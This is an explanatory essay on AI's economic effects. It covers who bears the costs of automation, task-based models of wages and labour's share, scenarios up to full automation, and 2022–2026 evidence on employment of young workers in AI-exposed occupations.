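# Democratic choice and market outcomes in the AI economy: who bears the costs and what policy can do

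## Background: market decisions and collective decisions about AI

The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy is partly about who should decide how employers use it and who should receive the income it produces. When an insurer replaces forty claims clerks with an AI system, the insurer and the vendor make the decision, and customers influence it less directly by buying cheaper policies. The clerks bear much of the cost but have no part in the decision. Some economists and politicians conclude that voters, legislatures and workers should have a say in the direction and terms of such changes. Others answer that almost everyone will be better off over time if firms and customers trade freely and a safety net supports people who lose out.

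"Leaving it to the market" usually means that firms choose what AI to build and buy under the same property, contract, employment and competition law that covers other purchases, and that the state helps afterwards with support such as unemployment benefits. "Deciding collectively" covers a wide range of measures, such as a union contract that requires notice before an employer brings in an AI system, a tax on automation (machines or software taking over tasks that people did before), or a state fund that owns shares in AI companies. None of these amounts to central planning, since a legislature can, for example, tax software more heavily and still let firms decide what to buy.

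Both are matters of degree, because governments already influence the choice. An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages and no such tax on a software subscription. American federal law generally requires employers with a hundred or more staff to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but not to negotiate over it, whereas European Union law requires employers to consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies. Governments also shape the market as large customers, for example when a school system chooses between software that helps teachers plan lessons and software that automates the lessons. A legislature that passes no law on AI therefore leaves in force policies that earlier legislatures wrote with other machines in mind. The current dispute is over how far to change those policies, and in which direction.

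### The total gain and who receives it

A change can enrich a country and leave many of its people worse off. Three people are enough to show how.

Ana owns a firm that earns 200 a year before she pays her staff. She pays Ben 60 and Carla 40 and keeps 100. Then an AI system takes over all of Carla's tasks, while nothing changes for Ben. Running the system uses 10 worth of chips, electricity and engineers' time, and the vendor charges exactly that. Carla finds another job, where she produces 20 and is paid 20.

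| | Before | AI costs 10 | AI costs 10, and Ana pays Carla 25 | AI costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 130 | 105 | 110 |
| Ben | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Carla | 40 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 210 | 210 | 190 |

With AI at a cost of 10, total income rises by 10. Ana gains 30 and Carla loses 20. If Ana gave Carla 25, both would be better off than at the start. Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of this test in 1939. The purchase of an AI system does not oblige Ana to pay Carla, and if she doesn't, Carla is 20 poorer. A forecast that AI will make a country richer is a forecast of total income, the bottom row of the table.

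Compensation itself also costs money, because a government that taxes Ana to pay Carla loses some of the money to administration and to whatever work or investment the tax discourages. If a quarter is lost, delivering 20 to Carla takes about 27 from Ana, who is still about 3 ahead. If two-fifths is lost, it takes about 33, which is more than Ana gained, so her gain is no longer enough to compensate Carla.

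The same numbers illustrate several terms economists use in this debate. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to owners of capital. Here it falls from 50 percent (100 of 200) to 38 percent (80 of 210). Economic rent is pay or profit above what it takes to keep a person in their job or an asset in its present use. Carla earned 40 in a job she would have kept for anything over 20, so about half her pay was rent.

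That rent explains the odd result in the last column. Suppose the AI system uses up 30 worth of resources. Ana still buys it because it costs less than Carla's wage of 40, and she gains 10. But the purchase uses up 30 to free a worker who can produce only 20 elsewhere, so total income falls to 190. This is a market failure because private incentives lead to a result that wastes society's resources. No compensation could make everyone whole, since there is no net gain to share. How many real layoffs resemble this case is an empirical question, and much of the argument for intervention depends on the answer.

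Who owns the vendor also matters. If the system uses up only 10, as in the second column, but the vendor charges 30 because Ana has no other supplier, the world is still 10 richer and the vendor collects 20 in economic rent. If the vendor is foreign, Ana, Ben and Carla together have 190, and their country is poorer than before. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton reached a similar conclusion in a formal model. They found that in countries that import AI from a monopolist, workers can lose both their jobs and their purchasing power, even when the AI raises productivity. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise the model in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, written for a volume of papers from a 2025 conference.

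Governments can act on such outcomes before or after the market determines incomes. Redistribution changes incomes afterwards through taxes and transfers, such as a tax on Ana that pays for a benefit to Carla. Steering acts beforehand and aims to change the kinds of AI that firms build and adopt. It might encourage the vendor to sell a complement, a tool that raises the value of Carla's effort instead of replacing it. Gene Sperling, who directed the White House National Economic Council under two presidents, wants a good deal of steering. He argues in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* that work gives people purpose and social connection that a cheque does not replace. If he is right, 25 may not compensate Carla at all, regardless of the figures in the table.

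Whichever moment a government chooses, it has to ask about incidence, meaning who ends up paying a tax or cost. Making the AI companies pay a tax determines only who is billed for it. If the vendor is taxed 5, it may charge Ana a higher price, and Ana may then give Ben a smaller raise.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold rise in a year. Businesses are adopting AI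 more slowly than its capabilities are growing. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the recent average was 40.7 percent, as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Customers and investors are both putting money into AI. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the American businesses in payment records held by the finance company Ramp paid for an AI product, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), and Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has recently sold shares to the public.

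A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can hold a job for 27 hours, because most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on such tasks. Models did worse when METR added tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at judgement tasks too. METR rated a recent model, Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

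Trials on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its own capabilities index, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) looks at tasks that OpenAI and Google employees hand to AI at work. He finds that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. The underlying figures are an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Naam disputes the extrapolation, not METR's own measurements, and an 80 percent standard is stricter than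 METR's usual 50. Still, the gap is too wide to ignore when estimating how many jobs AI can take over.

The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human completion times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the measure on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on the chart.

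Adoption figures need similar care, because they range from a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten depending on whom the survey covers. The Census Bureau samples employers of every size, most of them small. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which may be more telling than the adoption rate. Use is widespread but so far light, which fits with nine in ten of the executives reporting no effect on employment over the previous three years.

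### Three scenarios for work

How much work AI will eventually take over is unknown, and the best policy may depend on the answer.

In the mildest case, AI remains a tool. People keep their occupations, AI speeds up parts of their work, and pay can rise with output. Few people end up in Carla's position, so ordinary unemployment insurance could provide most of the support needed, and the main risks of public action would be slowing useful technology or protecting jobs that need no help. The evidence from firms in 2026 fits this case best, but it covers only the systems that firms had installed by then and the few hours a week they used them.

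Under partial automation, AI takes over large parts of many occupations but leaves plenty for people to do. Carla's experience becomes common. Because displaced workers still have jobs to move to, retraining makes sense, and so does wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the pay a worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. The number of jobs depends heavily on new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before a technology created the need for it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expects AI to replace most programmers and still create more jobs than it destroys, as earlier technologies did. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described an economy growing by 10 percent a year in which 20 percent of people have no job. Sperling, who reports both views, bases his own plan on job losses that are unprecedented but do not end most human work.

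Near-full automation is a different problem. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise, wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work, and labour's share of income tends towards zero even though people still do some jobs. Wages need not approach zero for this to happen. If they stayed at 100 while total income grew from 200 to 20,000, workers would earn as much as before but receive only 0.5% of the total. Almost all income would then reach people through what they own or what the state pays them. Wage insurance would cover little income, and taxes on wages would raise little money. The conference organisers had asked contributors to assume AI this powerful, so Restrepo was describing its consequences rather than forecasting its arrival. Another contributor, Ben Jones, gives a reason to expect delay. Even with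 unlimited machine intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people willing to adopt the results.

Governments have to choose policies before they know how far automation will go. Payments designed for near-full automation would be a costly way to help a few displaced clerks, while a retraining scheme would be useless to people with no jobs to train for. Sperling favours measures that a government can scale up or down as the disruption unfolds, though he concedes that none of the available options will seem sweeping enough to people who expect machines to outperform humans at most tasks soon.

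How AI affects any one person depends on a chain of decisions. Developers and their investors choose what to build, and steering policies act on that choice. Employers then decide what to adopt, alone or in bargaining with their staff. These decisions shape wages and profits, and taxes, income support and insurance change what people have left. The remaining profit goes to whoever owns the AI companies and the compute (the chips and data centres that train and run the models). Public shares in those companies and publicly owned compute would change who the owners are, and therefore who funds and chooses what is built next.

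## How automation changes wages and labour's share of income

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks, because machines seldom take over a whole occupation at once. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. If a machine can do a task, the firm uses either the machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper.

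Automation increases the range of tasks that machines can do. Workers lose those tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But firms automate only when machines are cheaper, so their costs fall, they sell more, and they need more of the work that people still do, which is the productivity effect. New tasks also create work for people. Software, for instance, replaced many clerks but created jobs in database design and computer security. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

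The simplest version of the model fits on one line. If each task takes a fixed share of spending and machines do a share *a* of the tasks, workers receive the rest of the income, and the average wage is

w = (1 − a)Y/L

where Y is total output and L is the number of workers. Take ten workers, an output of 1,000 and machines that do 40 percent of the tasks. Workers receive 600, or 60 each. If automation raises *a* from 0.40 to 0.45 and output stays the same, the wage drops to 55. Output has to reach 1,091 to bring it back to 60, so the average wage rises only if output grows by more than about 9 percent. Suppose output does reach 1,091 and new tasks later return *a* to 0.40. The wage is then about 65, because workers have their old share of a larger total. In the full model spending also shifts between tasks as their prices change, an effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider small.

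Horse-powered reapers and harvesters cut labour's share of American farm income from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. Demand for labour still rose nationally, as activity moved from farms to industry, which paid out more of its income in wages. Labour's share of industrial income also grew, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, as factories created new kinds of jobs.

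The same balance lasted for four decades after the Second World War and then ended. The table shows Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how much different effects changed total American wages per head, in percent a year. It leaves out two smaller effects, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement by automation | −0.48 | −0.70 |
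| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Actual growth in wages per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |

In the earlier period, new tasks made up for nearly all the displacement. In the later one they made up for only half, and the shortfall reduced demand for labour by about 10 percent over thirty years. Slower productivity growth held demand back by more than that, so automation alone does not explain the wage slowdown. The estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo took changes in labour's share in several dozen industries, removed what wages and the cost of capital could explain, and attributed the remaining falls to automation and the remaining rises to new tasks. They compared the results with separate measures of both, but their method would still count a fall caused by, say, a few firms gaining market power as automation.

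### So-so automation

Whether output grows by the 9 percent needed to keep the average wage from falling depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers. Suppose for now that the economy's total stock of machines is fixed. If firms automate another 5 percent of tasks with machines that are 10 percent cheaper than the workers, output rises by only about 0.5 percent and the average wage falls by about 8 percent. If the machines do the same tasks for a tenth of the workers' cost, output rises by about 12 percent and the average wage by about 3 percent. The average wage stays the same if the machines cost roughly 18 percent of what the workers did.

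Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that do a task just well enough to be worth buying, and consider them a greater threat to wages than brilliant ones. Their example is automated customer service, which displaced many telephone agents and which most people consider worse than the agents. Some uses of AI may belong in the same category. A machine saves more where workers are scarce and expensive, so the same machine can be so-so in one place and valuable in another. That may be why automation seems to have done more for labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing fast, than in the United States.

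Investment makes the outlook better than these figures suggest. If firms respond by building more machines, output grows further and the people who do the remaining tasks gain. In the extreme case, where firms can get any number of machines at a constant cost and nobody earns rents, all automation that saves money raises the average wage, though some groups can still lose. So-so automation then raises the average wage only slightly. It does harm when investment doesn't keep up with it, or when the displaced workers had been earning rents.

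### High pay and wasteful automation

Automation can be wasteful when workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere. If a worker earns 30 but would produce only 20 elsewhere, a firm saves 5 by replacing her with a machine that costs 25. Society loses 5 because the machine costs 25 and the labour it frees is worth only 20.

Automating an overpaid job can make an economy less efficient. A firm that must pay a wage of 30 hires only as long as another worker brings in at least 30, so it already employs fewer people than would be efficient. Automation then moves a worker from a job that produces 30 to one that produces 20.

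Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) point out in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms have a reason to target jobs that pay rents, meaning pay above what is needed to attract workers to the job. If two workers are equally productive and a machine that could replace either one costs 25, the firm will replace the worker who earns 30 and keep the one who earns 22. Rents can come from bargaining power, licensing rules, or an employer's decision to pay above the going rate to keep staff motivated. Extra pay for dangerous or dreary work is not a rent, because it compensates for a real burden, and automating such work need not be wasteful.

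Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how automation affected American wages by dividing workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and immigrant status, and comparing the groups' pay in 1980 and 2016. They used the spread of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery in each group's industries, and the amount of routine work the group did there, to estimate the share of its tasks lost to automation. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, a group's average pay fell by about 20 percent relative to other groups.

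Acemoglu and Restrepo find evidence that automation disproportionately replaced jobs that paid rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, pay fell by 16 percent in the lower part of the group's pay range and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles, where they expect the jobs with the largest rents to be. If automation had replaced jobs at random, pay would have fallen about equally at every level. Exposed workers had also moved out of jobs with other signs of rents: unusually high pay compared with similar workers, large losses for those laid off, or few resignations. The different measures put the lost rents at between 19 and 45 percent of what the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35 percent.

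By these estimates, automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in pay inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016, and lost rents account for about a fifth of that effect. Cost savings from automation should have raised American productivity by 3 percent over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 2.7 points of that gain, leaving 0.3. Automation raised the average real wage by 0.5 percent, compared with the 4.5 percent expected without the loss of rents. For men without a college degree, it cut real wages by about 8 percent.

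The wage results look more reliable than the productivity result. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that every kind of automation saves 30 percent of costs, a figure taken from industrial robots. If the true saving were 60 percent, the productivity gain would roughly double, and lost rents would offset a little under half of it instead of nine-tenths. The result depends as much on the size of the rents. With a wage premium of 20 percent, the loss offsets 60 percent of the gain, and with a premium of 50 percent, automation makes the country slightly less productive than it would have been without it. There is some sign that the loss has shrunk over time, which makes sense if firms automate the highest-rent jobs first. None of the data covers generative AI, so they cannot show whether the jobs it takes over pay similar rents.

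### When a falling labour share raises wages

Under the wage formula, workers can be better off even when labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is the normal case in rich countries. American workers' share of income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and they think this made wages rise faster. They prove that in a competitive economy the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Where capital is plentiful, reserving many tasks for people lowers output so much that wages are lower, even though workers receive a larger share of income.

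One study of the United States and eleven other industrialised countries estimates that in all twelve, labour's share of income is above the level that would maximise wages. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share, for instance from 60 percent to 59.4 percent, would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent. The study estimates that the long decline in the share accounts for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

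That number deserves caution because the formula behind it compares dollars of capital with hours of work, and the result depends on those units. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars would shrink the estimated gain and could turn it into a loss. Autor and Kausik also limit their result to competitive economies. They expect wages to fall along with labour's share when the cause is firms extracting rents or using market power. Acemoglu and Restrepo also conclude that automation raises average wages in competitive markets, so the two pairs disagree only about how far real labour markets are from being competitive.

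The effect on wages and labour's share also depends heavily on how well AI substitutes for people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which wages rise if AI and labour are complements overall, but labour's share falls because output grows faster than pay. In the same model, wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour.

AI can raise some workers' pay while lowering that of others. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy with three types of worker. Customer service agents and routine coders compete directly with AI. Their pay follows the price of the AI that could replace them, so it falls in absolute terms as AI improves, regardless of how many of them there are. Teachers and doctors use AI but do not compete with it, and their pay keeps pace with the economy. Pay for the engineers who build AI grows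 faster than total output, because other industries have to match what AI firms offer them. If a single company controlled the supply of AI, it would charge more and sell less. That would slow the fall in pay for the first group and narrow the pay gap between workers, but it would also reduce total output. Average wages can rise throughout, even as the first group's pay falls.

### When AI can do every essential task

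So far, people have done some tasks that machines cannot, and the scarcity of their work has supported their pay. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do all the work people do, so an employer would have no reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost. Several economists have worked out the consequences.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy with two kinds of work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and Restrepo suggests energy, food and scientific research as examples. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary. In the model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people sometimes do it too. Some supplementary work stays entirely human, but its pay is also capped, because employers would automate it if wages rose above the cost of doing so. Average wages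 end up higher than they were before AGI, but they stop growing.

By Restrepo's figures, computers could eventually have far more computing capacity than all human brains combined, but they now have far less. Estimates of the human brain's capacity run up to about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 10²⁸ for ten billion people. The world's computers now manage about 10²¹, and he cites a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴.

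Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing they require and assume that automation advances from the least demanding to the most. In their model, wages rise at first because the economy becomes more productive. Wages later fall, possibly well before machines can do everything, as displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Once the last task is automated, wages collapse to the cost of using a machine for the same work. In simulations of full automation within 20 years and within five, wages collapsed in both cases while the economy grew up to about ten times as fast as it would have under ordinary automation.

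Machines cap human pay in both models, but the level of the cap differs. In Korinek and Suh's model, a unit of capital does any automated task as well as a unit of labour, so a worker's pay is eventually capped at the modest return on a unit of capital. In Restrepo's model, the computing needed to replace a worker varies with the work and can be very large, so the cap can be much higher. Nobody yet knows which model is closer to the truth.

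New tasks gave displaced farmhands other work, but Korinek and Suh doubt that they would do the same for workers displaced by AI. They regard new jobs as new combinations of existing basic mental functions. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, combines defining a goal, drafting text, reading the result and judging it. An AI that can perform all the basic functions could do a new job as soon as someone invents it.

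Their results are much less bleak if some of the assumptions change:

- If automation is slow enough, Korinek and Suh find, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. What counts is whether investment keeps up. In one simulation AI automates a large block of office work quickly but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once the stock of capital has grown enough to make labour scarce again.
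- Society may reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even after machines can do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing under full automation.
- Scarce natural resources work against labour. If minerals or other fixed inputs hold back growth, wages can collapse without the compensation of a booming economy.

Deliberately slowing automation could also raise wages a good deal in their model, at the price of giving up a growing fraction of output.

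Physical work may slow automation somewhat, even if nobody intends it to. Restrepo allows machines to do manual jobs, but *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies his assumptions to reflect that moving and handling objects takes far more computing than its ease for humans suggests. If essential physical tasks require enough computing to automate, people keep doing them for a long time and labour keeps a positive share of income. That share lasts indefinitely only if the tasks are impossible to automate or computing power stops growing.

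A machine can replace a whole job only if it can do every task in it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the consequences. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, they can fully automate 59 percent of jobs with five randomly drawn core tasks, leaving 41 percent to people. At 99 percent of tasks, only 5 percent of these jobs stay with people. Close to full automation, labour income and the number of jobs people hold shrink at the same rate, so labour's share disappears mainly because fewer people have work. By contrast, in an earlier model by Ray and Mookherjee, real wages rise without limit even as labour's share goes to zero.

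Automation's effect on inequality depends on who owns the machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set out a baseline in which governments adopt no new policies. They assume that AI improves faster than human skills, and that most of the income goes to whichever input is scarcest in the long run.

| | AI remains a tool | AI does some essential tasks alone | AI does all essential tasks |
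|---|---|---|---|
| What limits growth | Human thinking | Tasks only people can do | Chips, robots and other physical capital |
| Labour's share in the long run | Settles at a positive level | Settles at a positive level | Falls towards zero |
| Inequality | Rises, then returns towards its old level | Rises for longer, then returns | Rises and stays high |

The share that goes to AI software itself shrinks towards zero in all three cases, because software is cheap to copy and the scarce input becomes either people's skills or the hardware that runs it. Before that happens, the owners of AI may collect very large incomes, and inequality could temporarily rise above its eventual level. The baseline doesn't specify how long this period lasts, and it could be long. Korinek and Suh also expect computing power to earn exceptional returns until investors have built enough of it. A developer with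 lasting market power could keep charging for software long after copying it had become nearly free.

In the third case, the distribution of income comes to match the distribution of capital. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite figures of 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. Each person has only one brain, which limits how unequal earnings from thinking can become, but there is no such limit on capital, and people can inherit it. Growiec and colleagues assume that capital will stay as concentrated as it is now unless policy changes that.

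## Who has gained and who has lost so far

### Robots and mass layoffs

Economists still disagree about how robots affected employment, even though robots are easier to count than software. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimates that one more robot per thousand workers cut the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compares industries across 17 countries and finds that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) finds that new service jobs in Germany fully made up for the factory jobs lost. Workers already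 in the plants tended to stay and take on new tasks, while most of the losses fell on young people entering the labour market.

Losing an established job is expensive even for people who find another. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left distressed firms still earned about 25 percent less years later than they would have otherwise. Losses are much larger when unemployment is high. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, covers American men who had at least three years in a job before a mass layoff. It put their lifetime losses at 1.4 years of previous earnings when unemployment was below 6 percent and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. For a man earning $60,000, that is $84,000 or $168,000.

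### Young workers in the Stanford payroll study

The early evidence on generative AI looks more like the German pattern than like a wave of layoffs. The most detailed American data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use these data to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They find no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

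An occupation is exposed if current AI can do or speed up many of its tasks. The study's main measure, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues devised, scores each task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these scores to rate each occupation's exposure and sort the occupations into five groups.

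Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110. The study's headline figure, a 19 percent shortfall, is how far 89 falls below 110, so nearly half of it reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

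Employers adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Young workers' chance of leaving or losing their jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Pay barely changed, and starting salaries for young recruits show no obvious link to exposure, though the data leave out bonuses and shares. People who miss out on a job because of AI are hard to find and help, because applicants cannot tell whether a vacancy would have existed without it.

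How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not the second. Among workers in their forties, employment grew slightly faster where working with AI was more common. One possible reason is that AI replaces knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes judgement gained from experience more valuable.

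Missing out on a first job does not have to damage a career permanently. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first, but that the loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. However, employers start hiring beginners again when a recession ends. If AI has permanently taken over beginners' tasks, today's graduates may find it harder to catch up.

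#### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test other explanations for the patterns they find and do not claim that AI caused them. The table compares the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with the change in the least exposed fifth. The figures are in percentage points and are adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

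| Adjustment | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates began to rise steeply in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for them changes little. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap by half or more, and of the four estimates in the bottom two rows, only the −9.1 is even marginally significant. This education adjustment removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college. But if graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect.

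The exposed occupations were also following a different trend from the others before ChatGPT. They pulled ahead by about 13 points early in the pandemic and have since fallen back by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain by November 2022. If the occupations had only been returning to normal, the fall would have ended then, but the gap kept widening for more than three years.

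The national size of the gap is the weakest part of the finding. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's customers are larger than the average firm, and the study follows only those that stayed in the data throughout. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the study's own summary, traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. It also acknowledges that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. Earlier versions of the study led with such an estimate. Young people in exposed occupations have very probably fallen behind, but it would be rash to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

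### Evidence from other data

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026, looks at unemployment instead. It uses a narrower definition of exposure that gives most weight to tasks people already automate with Claude at work. Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 percent. The paper compares the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no measured exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards. After late 2022, unemployment in the two groups changed by almost the same amount. The method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, so it would have picked up a doubling of exposed workers' unemployment from 3 to 6 percent, but not a small rise.

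Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a research review by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

But unemployment figures for an occupation can miss people who never got a job in it. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, classifies unemployed people by their last occupation. Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, point out in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that a computer science graduate who never finds a programming job will not appear as an unemployed programmer. They therefore looked at how people aged 20 to 24 enter work. The rate at which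 young newcomers to the labour force went straight into the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while layoffs had not risen. Even if every missing job had left someone unemployed, the overall unemployment rate would have been only 0.1 percentage points higher.

Anthropic's economists also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than they had been in 2022, though the result is only just statistically significant. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

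The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with ties to the labour movement, doubts that AI is behind the weak market for young workers. It argues in *Class of 2026* that young graduates do work that is much more exposed to AI than the work of young people without degrees, so AI should have hurt graduates more. Instead, unemployment has risen by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years. The institute also finds that 85 percent of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023.

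More recent data support the institute. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion.

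The comparison with non-graduates has a weakness, though, because AI could be reducing openings for both groups and raising their unemployment rates together. Many exposed jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, do not require a degree, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among occupations with few graduates.

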